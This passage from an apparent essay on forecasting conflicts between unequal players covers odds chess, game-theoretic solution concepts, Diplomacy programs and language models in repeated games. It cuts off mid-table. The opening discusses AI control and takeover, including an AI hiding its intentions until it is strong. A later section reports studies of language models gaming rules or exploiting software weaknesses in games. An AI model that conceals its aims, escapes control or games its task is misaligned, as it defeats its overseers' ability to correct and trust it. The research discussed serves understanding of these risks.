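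The Leela bots weaken his evidence. He won easily at queen odds against an engine that did not account for an amateur's mistakes, so those wins led to too low an estimate of the advantage a weaker side needs. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends a few games against Leela to anyone who feels sure that material advantages outweigh intelligence.

His general claim still stands, though. One reader of that post, who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Miles's comparison holds when the start is level and the gap in skill is large. We can't use it to predict who will win without knowing what each side starts with.

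Nobody knows how many soldiers or power stations are equivalent to a queen, and titotal says that his games provide very little evidence about this. He expects that a 30% advantage in numbers would not be nearly enough to defeat a more intelligent side, since generals have often won while heavily outnumbered. He adds that the world favours the more intelligent side more than chess does, because it has secrets, new technology, defections and many more possible strategies.

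Some of titotal's readers thought that he had assumed away the hardest part. In odds chess, both players see the missing queen and know that the game has begun. An AI that planned to take over would have reason to hide its intentions until it was no longer weak, so discovering it early would be a contest of intelligence. Another reader noted that people regularly beat computer opponents in strategy games because they are better strategists, even when the designers give the computer extra resources.

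*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* treats odds chess as a small model of AI control, the plan to restrict an AI that may be hostile while using it for research. Its author doubts the plan will work, because the author expects that people will struggle to tell good research from AI-written research that only looks good, and that developers will keep making the AI more capable even as it becomes more likely to escape. Chess games against a handicapped engine provide no evidence on either point.

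The post also quotes a list of handicaps such an AI might have, including little practice and no chance to try again after a failure. The Leela bots had hundreds of thousands of practice games from the handicapped position and could lose any number of them. An AI making its first attempt against real safeguards would lack that practice, so the bots' results probably overstate how well it would do with a comparable disadvantage.

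## Choosing a solution concept when interests only partly conflict

Chess, poker and matching pennies are zero-sum, but many conflicts are not. Two firms in a price war can both lose money, and two countries can both gain from a treaty while disagreeing about its terms. A forecaster can still work out what each side can guarantee itself, but a wide range of results may be consistent with those guarantees. To narrow the range, the forecaster has to choose a solution concept, and different concepts can give different forecasts for the same game.

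In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must either swerve or drive straight. The payoffs below come from Robert Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). The first number in each cell is the stronger player's payoff and the second is the weaker player's.

| | Weaker player swerves | Weaker player drives straight |
|---|---|---|
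| **Stronger player swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Stronger player drives straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver would most like to drive straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both.

### Why Chicken has no single value

A driver who swerves gets 6 or 2, and a driver who goes straight gets 7 or 0. Always swerving therefore guarantees 2, which is each player's security level. Randomising can't guarantee more, because a driver who swerves with probability *p* gets only 2*p* on average against someone who drives straight.

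In a zero-sum game, the two players' security levels add up to 0, and so do their payoffs in every outcome. In Chicken, the security levels add up to 4, while the drivers' payoffs add up to 12 if both swerve, 9 if only one does and 0 if they crash. The forecaster knows that a driver who always swerves will get at least 2, but not whether the driver will get 2 or 6.

The minimax theorem's ceiling is also less useful here. Either driver can hold the other to at most 2 by driving straight, but if both drive straight, they crash and get 0 each.

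### Three Nash equilibria

If the stronger player drives straight and the weaker player swerves, their payoffs are 7 and 2. The stronger player would get only 6 by swerving, and the weaker player would get 0 by driving straight. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same outcome with the roles reversed is another. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 1 by driving straight.

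The third equilibrium is mixed. Suppose the opponent swerves with probability *q*. Swerving then earns 6q + 2(1 − q) = 4q + 2 on average, and driving straight earns 7q. Both earn 14/3, or about 4.67, when q = 2/3. If each driver swerves two-thirds of the time, neither can do better by changing alone, and they crash one time in nine.

Unlike Row's equilibrium mix in the earlier zero-sum game, which guaranteed the value against any opponent, the equilibrium mix in Chicken can leave a driver worse off than always swerving would. Against someone who always drives straight, the mix earns 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, which is less than a driver can guarantee by always swerving.

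Players also can't safely combine strategies from different equilibria in these games. In a zero-sum game, a player can choose any optimal strategy without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. In Chicken, the drivers crash if each follows their own preferred equilibrium.

### Correlated equilibrium

Drivers can do better than in the mixed equilibrium if they act on correlated signals. For example, a mediator could pick one of the three outcomes other than a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tell each driver only that driver's own move.

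- A driver told to go straight knows that the mediator told the other to swerve. Obeying earns 7, and swerving would earn 6.
- A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Obeying earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and going straight would earn (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

Neither driver gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Each expects a payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, compared with 4.5 if they tossed a coin to choose between the two pure equilibria. The mediator must keep each driver's instruction secret from the other, because a driver who knew that both had been told to swerve would go straight.

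Aumann showed that correlated equilibrium applies even without a mediator. Suppose the players have a common prior, so their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. Suppose it is also common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff. The probabilities that an outside observer with the same prior assigns to the possible combinations of moves should then form a correlated equilibrium.

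Under Aumann's conditions, driving straight must be worthwhile for a driver told to do it, which is true only if the other driver will swerve at least two-thirds of the time. Each result in which only one driver swerves must therefore be at least twice as likely as a crash, so the chance of a crash is at most 1/5. By similar reasoning, the chance that both drivers swerve is at most 1/2. But the forecaster still can't tell which driver will give way, because the conditions allow a forecast in which only the weaker player is certain to swerve, and also one in which only the stronger player is.

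### What rationality alone allows

A common prior is a strong assumption. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what a forecaster could infer without it. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the opponent will do. That belief may give positive probability only to strategies the opponent could justify in the same way, and so on.

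In Chicken, the stronger player can justify driving straight by expecting the weaker player to swerve, which would be rational for the weaker player if it expected the stronger player to drive straight. The weaker player can justify driving straight by the same argument, and either player can justify swerving by expecting the other to drive straight. Rationalizability therefore allows every outcome, including a crash between two rational players.

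Rationalizability does exclude strategies in other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With Aumann's payoffs, they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so only defecting is rationalizable. Every concept in the table below would forecast a payoff of 1 each for that game.

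| Concept | Forecast for Chicken |
|---|---|
| Security level | At least 2 for a driver who plays safe, and 6 each if both do |
| Pure Nash equilibrium | 7 for one driver and 2 for the other |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 14/3 each on average, with a crash one time in nine |
| Correlated equilibrium, with the mediator above | 5 each on average, with no crashes |
| Rationalizability | Any of the four results |

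Bernheim thought that choosing among rationalizable strategies was a matter of psychology. He borrowed an example about two people who have to meet in New York without arranging a place. Two locals would probably go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building. If a local has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, neither place is the obvious choice, so they may miss each other even if both are rational.

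He also gave an example in which the players might not choose the only Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium gives each of them a payoff of 3, but if they instead try to outguess each other with two other strategies, they average 3.5 each, provided they are equally good at guessing. Those strategies are also rationalizable, so a unique equilibrium doesn't guarantee a correct forecast.

### When the weaker player commits first

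None of the concepts favours the stronger player in Chicken, because the payoffs are the same for both and a beginner can work out the best replies. Suppose the weaker player locks its steering wheel so that it can only drive straight, and the stronger player sees this. The stronger player now gets 2 if it swerves and 0 if it crashes, so it does best to swerve, however intelligent it is, and the weaker player gets 7.

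The weaker player may not even need the lock. A stronger player that could foresee every choice would win every round of matching pennies, but in Chicken this foresight can be a disadvantage. If the weaker player knows that the stronger player will predict its choice correctly and then choose its best response, the weaker player can decide to drive straight, and the stronger player will foresee this and swerve.

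The stronger player might try to prevent this by threatening to drive straight whatever happens. If the weaker player believed the threat and swerved, the result would be a Nash equilibrium. But if the weaker player had already locked its wheel, the stronger player would lose 2 by carrying out the threat. Pearce noted that when players move in sequence, their information often lets us rule out unreasonable equilibria like this one. The threat works only if the stronger player commits itself before the weaker player does.

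The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of such commitments in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He argued that intelligence, money and military strength are often disadvantages in bargaining, partly because a sophisticated negotiator finds it hard to seem as stubborn as someone who really is stubborn. A threat of mutual destruction also can't deter an opponent who doesn't understand it.

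His main example is the sale of a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The seller would accept $16,000, but both know the buyer would pay more. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If he can prove to the seller that he made the bet, the seller does best to accept $16,000.

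This can go wrong in several ways. The seller may commit to $19,000 first, or may pay the third party to cancel the bet. If buyer and seller bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before receiving the other's, and then there is no sale. A person has an advantage if the other side knows they can't be reached, because no message can deter them from committing.

### When the stronger player commits first

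If the stronger player locks its wheel first, it gets 7 and the weaker player gets 2. Strength can make this more likely, because a player that sees the need for a commitment sooner, or can build a more reliable lock, may be able to act first. Schelling also pointed out that a union negotiating with many employers can stake its reputation on refusing to compromise, which an employer with only one plant can't do, because a concession to one employer would weaken the union's position with the others.

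Strength can also make a commitment harder to believe. If people think a clever driver could pick any lock, they may doubt that it will drive straight. Its threat can still work even if it is probably a bluff, because swerving is better than driving straight once the chance that the other driver will go straight exceeds 1/3.

Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, studied bargaining in which both sides try to commit but may later turn out to be free to compromise. As both sides' power to commit shrinks to zero, the result approaches a generalized Nash bargaining solution. This solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each raised to a power that reflects that side's bargaining weight. It is a different concept from Nash equilibrium.

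Schelling's evidence is mostly invented cases and familiar practices, such as union leaders stirring up their members before wage talks so that the leaders can't accept less. He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it constantly in five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. He admits that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using the tactic deliberately. A forecaster should therefore find out who can commit first, and whether the other side would see the commitment, before giving much weight to who is cleverer.

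### What players must know to reach a Nash equilibrium

When nobody can commit, a forecaster might still expect a Nash equilibrium. Aumann found the usual justification circular, since each player plays its equilibrium strategy only because it expects the other to do the same. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players would have to know for an equilibrium to result. If every player knows what the others will do and makes the best reply, the result is an equilibrium by definition.

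Players usually have only a conjecture, a set of probabilities for the others' choices. In a two-player game, Aumann and Brandenburger proved that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know three things:

1. the payoffs
2. that both of them are rational, meaning that each maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs
3. each other's conjectures

They count a player as knowing something if the player assigns it probability 1. Each player must know these facts but doesn't have to know that the other knows them, so two players don't need common knowledge.

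The third condition rules out some crashes in Chicken. Two rational drivers will crash if each is sure that the other will swerve. But if the stronger player knows about the weaker one's belief, it can work out that the weaker one will drive straight. So the players can't both hold these conjectures if each knows the other's.

With three or more players, the conditions also include a common prior and common knowledge of the players' conjectures. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt decides whether to bet that their coins will match. He gets 3 if he bets and they match, 0 if he bets and they differ, and 2 if he doesn't bet. The coins match half the time in the only Nash equilibrium, so betting would give Matt 1.5 on average, and he declines.

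Aumann and Brandenburger then describe a situation in which all three know one another's conjectures and share a common prior, but Matt thinks the coins will match three-quarters of the time. His expected payoff from betting is 3 × 3/4 = 2.25, so he bets. Matt still thinks each coin is fair on its own, and everyone is rational, but the result isn't an equilibrium because the conjectures are not common knowledge.

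These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players may reach an equilibrium by accident. They can hold in ordinary life. For example, a car buyer may know the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so know what he expects of her.

When one player is much stronger, the condition about conjectures is hard to meet because the weaker player probably can't tell what the stronger one expects, even if the stronger one knows what the weaker one expects. The forecaster may do better to predict the weaker player's behaviour first and then work out the stronger player's best reply. Suppose the weaker player swerves 80% of the time against any opponent. The stronger player earns 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 on average by driving straight, compared with 5.2 by swerving. When it drives straight, the weaker player averages 1.6. Being good at prediction helps the stronger player here because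 the weaker player doesn't exploit that ability.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

Repeating a game usually makes more results possible. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a version of the folk theorem that covers two-player games repeated endlessly. If the players care enough about future rounds, some equilibrium gives them any average payoffs they could produce together, provided each player gets more than the other could hold them to.

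In Chicken, both drivers can keep swerving and get 6 each round. To enforce this, they agree that if one driver ever goes straight, the other will go straight in every later round and the cheat will have to swerve. Suppose each driver values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. Cheating is worth 7 immediately and 2 in every later round, so it doesn't pay if

6/(1 − δ) ≥ 7 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

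This holds whenever δ is at least 1/5, so the drivers need little patience. But other agreements are also equilibria. The drivers can take turns swerving and average about 4.5 each, or one can always drive straight while the other always swerves. The stronger player's average could be almost anywhere between 2 and 7. Repeating a two-player zero-sum game doesn't create such a range, because any payoff above one player's security level leaves the other below its own.

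A known final round doesn't necessarily help the forecaster. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, rational players will defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a very small doubt about the players' payoffs can make this argument fail. If the match is long enough, almost any average payoffs above the players' security levels are again possible.

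The folk theorem can hold even when players can't see each other's moves. Firms, for example, may see the market price but not how much their rivals produced. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that patient players can still support the same range of payoffs if the public evidence lets them tell one player's cheating from another's.

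Nothing in the theorem identifies which equilibrium the players will reach. For that, the forecaster needs to know their history and habits.

### Diplomacy and the problem of conventions

The board game Diplomacy shows how much habits can matter. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives an example of how the orders work.

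Suppose France and Germany each order one unit into Burgundy. The units block each other, so neither gets in. If France orders a second unit to support the first, France has two units against one and succeeds.

Players can also support one another's units, and they almost always need this help to win. Support works only if it exactly matches the other unit's order, so allies have to expect the same plan, which they can't discuss in the "no-press" version. The seven players compete for a single point, so the whole game is zero-sum, but any two of them can gain together at the others' expense. The minimax theorem covers only two-player games, so it gives no value for this one.

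Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tested it on a two-player zero-sum version of the game, France against Austria. DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck, even though the players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. Like KataGo, DORA was still highly exploitable, and a program trained to beat it won about 86% of games against DORA's most robust version.

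In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of a program among six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, the single copy would score 1/7, or 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), had learned from human games. The "human-started" program began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play.

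| Single copy | Six copies | Single copy's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |

The two DORA runs used the same method with different random seeds, yet each did badly among six copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues think the runs reached different equilibria, much as some countries drive on the left and others on the right, so skill in one did not carry over to the other.

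This explanation is plausible but unproven. DORA's training method is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium only in certain kinds of games, which don't include seven-player Diplomacy. Six copies of one program also share the same habits, which puts any outsider at a disadvantage. Skill still mattered somewhat, since DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitated people. SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents but lost heavily when it played alone against six DORAs, so a forecaster can't rank these programs without knowing who else is playing.

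Later programs kept closer to human conventions. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that rewards a program for good results but penalises it for straying from a model of human play. In simplified form, the program chooses its move probabilities π to maximise

expected payoff − λ × KL(π, human model)

KL measures how far π is from the probabilities in the human model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With a very large λ the program only imitates people, and with λ at 0 it ignores their conventions. Programs with λ between these extremes predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, and played much better. Meta's Cicero (2022), which negotiated with people in writing, also planned its moves using a model of human play.

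### Language models in repeated games

Language models may not follow a partner's conventions, even though they learn from human writing. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play many two-player games against one another and against simple, human-like strategies. The models did well in games that reward self-interest and worse in games that require coordination. All three models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

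In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the match after its partner had defected once. The threat of such a punishment can support cooperation, as it does in the folk theorem. But if a partner defects by mistake and then responds to the punishment by defecting too, both players get 1 a round from then on instead of 2, using Aumann's payoffs.

GPT-4 had a different problem in Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. In Aumann's version, if they meet, the one whose favourite event it is gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, both get nothing. They can average 1.5 each by taking turns, but Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 failed to follow a partner who alternated. A player who always chooses its own favourite against such a partner averages only 1, and the partner averages 0.5.

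## Allowing for moves and information the forecaster cannot see

A forecaster using a solution concept can only predict moves they have listed. The table for Chicken gives each driver two moves, but a real driver might also brake, or know that the other car's steering has failed. Omissions like these can make a forecast wrong even in two-player zero-sum games.

Hidden moves cause less trouble than moves missing from the list of possible moves. In Kriegspiel, where the players can't see each other's pieces, a strategy is a plan with a move for every sequence of announcements the player might hear from the umpire. A table of these plans has the same form as any other, so von Neumann's theorem still applies and the game has a value. In principle, the forecaster can still predict the average result. If the list omits a move, however, the table is wrong.

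### Why an extra option can't lower the value

Suppose the forecaster's table *A* omits some of Row's options. The full table *A′* has the same columns and some extra rows. Row's optimal mix in *A* guarantees at least V(A). Row can use the same mix in *A′*, giving the extra rows probability 0, and it earns as much against every column as before. Row's best guarantee in *A′* is therefore at least as high:

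V(A′) ≥ V(A)

If Row is the stronger player and only Row has unlisted options, the value calculated from the incomplete table is either right or too low for Row. Options missing from the weaker player's list can make the value too high, so if both lists are incomplete, it could be too high or too low.

In Chicken, too, an extra option can't lower a driver's security level, but it can lower the driver's actual payoff, so removing one by locking the steering wheel could help.

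### A third action in matching pennies

Matching pennies has value 0. Suppose Row also has a third action that the forecaster has not listed:

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1 | 1 |
| **Row's third action** | 2 | 0 |

The third action always earns Row one point more than showing heads, so Row should never show heads. If Row plays tails and the third action equally often, it averages (−1 + 2)/2 = 1/2 against heads and (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 against tails. If Column shows heads a quarter of the time, tails earns Row −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2 and the third action earns 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. The true value is therefore 1/2.

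A Column player who doesn't know about the third action will probably keep tossing a fair coin. That strategy holds an opponent using only the known actions to an average of 0, but the third action earns an average of (2 + 0)/2 = 1 a round against it. The ceiling described earlier fails here because the table left out the third action.

How long Row can keep winning an average of 1 a round depends on what Column sees. The ordinary game pays only 1 or −1, so if Column sees the score after each round, a payoff of 2 or 0 reveals the third action the first time Row uses it. Column can then show heads less often and reduce its average loss to 1/2 a round. If Column sees only the final total, it may lose an average of 1 a round for the whole match.

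Some missing options make no difference. The value would still be 0 if the third action gave a payoff of 0 against both columns, but it would be 100 if the action gave 100 against both. The forecaster can't tell from the listed rows how large the error might be.

### Private information

The same proof covers private information. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two games Row and Column will play. Row gets 1 in the first game if Row plays Top and Column plays Left, and 1 in the second if Row plays Bottom and Column plays Right. Otherwise, Row gets 0.

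If neither player sees the coin, both do best by playing each of their two moves half the time, and Row averages 1/4. If Row secretly sees it, Row can play Top in the first game and Bottom in the second. Row then wins half the time whichever column the opponent chooses, so the value rises to 1/2.

Seeing the coin gives Row new strategies, such as "Top after heads and Bottom after tails", and takes none away, because Row can ignore the coin. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) uses a theorem by Pęski to derive the general result that more information can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game. It also notes that in other games more information can hurt some or even all of the players. The driver in Chicken who could foresee the other's choice was one example.

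Using private information can also reveal it. If one coin toss decides which game is played throughout a long match, Column can work out from Row's first Top that they are playing the first game and play Right from then on, so Row wins nothing more. Row can still average 1/4 a round by ignoring the coin, so having the information does no harm, but it may be worth much less than in a single round.

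### Players who don't have the same list

So far the calculation has used only the forecaster's list, but a player's own list may also be incomplete. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) gives an example with two players, A and B. A moves first and can either stop the game, which gives each player a payoff of 1, or pass the move to B. B then chooses between Down, which gives A 2 and B 3, and Across, which gives A 0 and B 2.

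If A knows all this, it expects B to choose Down, so it passes and they get 2 and 3. If A has never thought of Down, it expects to get 0 by passing, so it stops the game and they get 1 each. Both players do worse when A doesn't know about Down, so B would gain by telling A about it. In the earlier game, Row's third action helped Row most when Column didn't know about it.

Halpern and Rêgo define a generalized Nash equilibrium, which gives each player a strategy for each version of the game that the player might believe is the real one. Each strategy must be a best reply within that version. In the example, stopping is a best reply for A in the version without Down, even though it is a poor choice in the real game. They prove that every game of this kind has at least one such equilibrium.

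Doubt about which moves another player knows can have the same effect as ignorance of a move. Suppose both players know about Down, but A thinks there is a probability *p* that B doesn't. If A expects B to choose Down whenever B knows of it, passing is worth 2(1 − *p*) to A and stopping is worth 1, so A stops if *p* is above 1/2. A forecaster who knows every move in the game could still get the result wrong, because the result also depends on what A thinks B knows.

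We can't model a player's ignorance of a move by deleting the move from the game. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012) explain why in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, using an example about concerts. Two friends can go to hear Bach or Stravinsky. She gets 3 and he gets 1 if they both go to Bach, she gets 1 and he gets 3 if they both go to Stravinsky, and both get nothing if they split up. There is also a Mozart concert, which he would prefer whatever she did. She would get 2 if they both went to it.

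Suppose the Mozart concert is out of town and he can only get there in her car. If she doesn't lend it to him, he can work out that she has given up a payoff of 2 and must be hoping for 3 at the Bach concert, so he goes there too. Now suppose the Mozart concert is in town, but he has never heard of it and she doesn't mention it. He can't conclude anything from her silence, so he might go to either of the other two concerts. He misses the Mozart concert in both cases, but the forecaster can predict where the friends will go only in the first.

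Giving the unknown possibility a probability of 0 doesn't work either. In another of their examples, an adviser sees which of two conditions holds and reports "0" or "1" to a decision maker, who then chooses policy 0 or policy 1. Both lose 1 if the policy doesn't fit the condition, and the adviser loses another 10 for a false report.

- If the decision maker had considered condition 1 but given it probability 0, a report of "1" would change her mind, because the adviser would have no reason to pay 10 for a lie.
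- If she had never thought of condition 1, she could only conclude that the adviser was acting irrationally, and she would choose policy 0.
- She might realise that she had missed something but guess wrongly what it was. If she imagined a condition in which the adviser's interests were opposed to hers, she would again choose policy 0.

In the chess examples, a surprising move from Deep Blue was already on the forecaster's list, so the forecaster only had to rate it higher. A player surprised by something missing from its list learns that the list is incomplete, but still has to guess what else is missing.

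For this reason Heifetz and colleagues prefer rationalizability to equilibrium. An equilibrium makes sense as the end of a learning process or as an agreement, but players who discover new moves partway through a game have no agreement about how to continue. The two approaches may be closer than this suggests, since Rêgo and Halpern (2007) showed in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* that generalized Nash equilibrium is closely related to rationalizability in games where everyone chooses once and is aware of everything.

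Both theories need a modeller who knows all the moves and which ones each player has thought of. They help a forecaster who knows more than the players, but a forecaster who doesn't know all the moves needs a different approach.

### What to do about a list that may be short

A player can suspect that an opponent has a move available without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a "virtual move" to the player's model of the game, with the player's best guess at the payoffs that would follow. They compare this to a chess program that searches a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is. Chess players know all the legal moves but can't work out all their consequences, so most of what lies ahead is similarly unknown to them.

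For example, suppose that in matching pennies Column thinks there is a 10% chance that Row has a third action. Column doesn't know which side of the coin this action beats, so it thinks the action is equally likely to give Row 2 against heads and 0 against tails, or the reverse. In a single round, Column's best strategy is still to toss a fair coin, so suspicion alone doesn't help it defend itself. If the third action exists, Column loses 1 on average, so its expected loss is 0.1.

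It can still help Column decide whether to play. Column should pay up to 0.1 to avoid the round. If it could find out whether the action existed and which side it punished, its expected loss would fall from 0.1 to 10% of 1/2, or 0.05, so this information is worth 0.05. Halpern and Rêgo give similar examples without numbers. A country that suspects its enemy has a new kind of weapon may be more willing to make peace, and someone who expects to learn about more options may delay a decision.

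Heifetz and colleagues describe a doctoral student who knows of two possible dissertation topics. His professor can suggest one of them or recommend a book. The student can't say what he will find in the book, but he expects to benefit from it, so he reads it and discovers a much better topic. He needs some reason to think the search will be worthwhile, and he has one because the professor's interests are the same as his. An opponent in a zero-sum game has no reason to help him in this way.

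A forecaster can use a virtual move the way Column does, but has to guess its probability and payoffs. These guesses can come from experience, such as how often similar forecasts failed because of something nobody had listed.

### Forecasting without knowing what the players know

The forecaster can do more when it has a complete list of moves and is unsure only of what the players know. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, worked out which results are possible if the players know certain things and possibly more.

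Their method extends Aumann's correlated equilibrium by imagining a mediator who also knows facts that affect the payoffs, such as whether a bank is solvent, and everything the players know. The mediator recommends a move to each player, with probabilities that may depend on all of this. The result is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if, for every player, every recommendation *a* and every other move *b*:

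expected payoff from *a* ≥ expected payoff from *b*, given what the player already knew and the recommendation itself

The mediator does not have to exist. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017), which applies the method to auctions, states the theorem that a result is a Bayes correlated equilibrium exactly when it could arise from equilibrium play under some extra information. The forecaster can therefore find every possible result without listing everything the players might have learned.

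The simplest example, in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (2016), has only one player, a bank depositor. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who leaves the money in gets *y* (between 0 and 1) if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it is insolvent. A depositor who withdraws the money, or "runs", gets 0 either way.

Let *g* be the chance that the depositor runs when the bank is solvent and *b* the chance when it is insolvent. A depositor will follow a recommendation to stay only if staying pays at least 0 on average:

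½(1 − g)y − ½(1 − b) ≥ 0, which gives b ≥ 1 − y + yg

If this holds, the depositor will also follow a recommendation to run. When *y* is 0.9, the condition is b ≥ 0.1 + 0.9g. Three kinds of information give very different forecasts:

- **No information.** Staying is worth (0.9 − 1)/2 = −0.05 on average, so the depositor always runs.
- **Full information.** The depositor runs only if the bank is insolvent, which is half the time.
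- **A misleading test.** A regulator publishes a bad result for 10% of insolvent banks and a good result for all the others. After a good result, the bank is solvent with probability 0.5/0.95, or about 53%. Staying is then worth exactly 0, so the depositor is willing to stay. The depositor runs only 5% of the time.

If the forecaster doesn't know what the depositor has learned, the chance of a run could be anything from 5% to 100%. The condition still excludes a depositor who always stays, or who is more likely to run from a solvent bank than from an insolvent one. The depositor's average payoff is easier to predict than the decision, because it must lie between 0 and 0.45.

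The range narrows if the forecaster knows that the depositor already has some information. Suppose the depositor has a private signal that is right with probability *q*, and may also have learned more. Using Bergemann and Morris's formula for this case, with *y* still at 0.9, gives these limits:

| Accuracy of the depositor's signal | Lowest chance of a run | Highest chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
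| No signal | 5% | 100% |
| 70% | 22% | 82% |
| 82.5% | 33% | 68% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

A depositor who knows everything relevant is the easiest to forecast, even if the forecaster doesn't know whether the bank is solvent. So if a stronger player is good at finding things out, its extra information can make the forecast more precise.

With more than one player, it also matters whether the players have the same information. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) consider two firms that each decide whether to invest. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. A firm that invests alone earns *x* in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones. If both invest, each gets an extra ε.

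Suppose *x* is 0.55. If ε is 0.05, each firm may invest in up to 63% of bad cases, and the firms reach this limit when they see the same signal and so always invest together. If ε is −0.05, the limit is 50%, and reaching it requires private signals that lead exactly one firm to invest whenever conditions are bad. A firm told to invest then knows neither the conditions nor what the other firm will do.

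These ranges depend on the forecaster having the right moves and payoffs, so they would not have revealed Row's third action. They also depend on the players allowing correctly for what the others might know. The theory does not cover a poker player who doesn't suspect that their opponent has seen their cards.

### Language models and moves outside the rules

A program that plays a game through software may be able to do more than make legal moves. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets the literal terms of a task in a way its designers did not intend. *Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) used tic-tac-toe to study this in three language models, o1, o3-mini and r1. It compared six sets of instructions. One was blank, and another gave the model the goal of winning. Others told it that it would do anything to succeed, that it was evil, or that it always found a creative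 way to win, even when the game looked hopeless.

A model told that it will "do anything to succeed" could reasonably take this as permission to ignore the rules, so breaking them is weak evidence of what it would do when simply asked to play. The blank and ordinary instructions are a fairer test of that.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested whether it matters what a model is told about its opponent. Five language models played two-player games against copies of themselves, in software with deliberate, exploitable weaknesses. One weakness gave a player private information about the opponent, and another gave it an extra way to influence the opponent. A forecast based on the rules would miss both advantages. Some models were told that their opponent was very weak, very capable or cutting-edge, while a control group was told nothing about its ability.

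How often the models exploited the weaknesses varied significantly between models and between games. The description of the opponent made little difference, changing the rate for most models by less than one standard error (a measure of how much a result is likely to vary by chance). These results give little support to the idea that a player looks outside the rules more often when it thinks it would lose a fair game. They don't rule it out, since each combination of model, game and description had only 5 to 15 runs of three games, and a description in a prompt may affect a model less than actually losing would.

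A forecaster therefore can't apply a rate measured for one model in one game to another model or game. The forecaster also can't assume that a model will follow the rules because its opponent is weak. If a game runs on software, the forecaster needs to find out what the software allows as well as what the rules allow, and to test the particular model in that setting.

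## Forecasting when the stronger player's objective is uncertain

A forecaster with a complete list of moves can still go wrong by misjudging what a player wants. So far, the forecaster and the players have usually known what each result is worth to each side, but in many conflicts each side knows only its own payoffs. In some games, even perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other by watching what the other does.

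### Matching pennies for ice cream and milk shakes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, imagined two people, A and B, who play matching pennies once a day. If they play for a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin. Neither can predict the other's next coin, but each knows the probabilities. Foster and Young then replaced the dollar with prizes:

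| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
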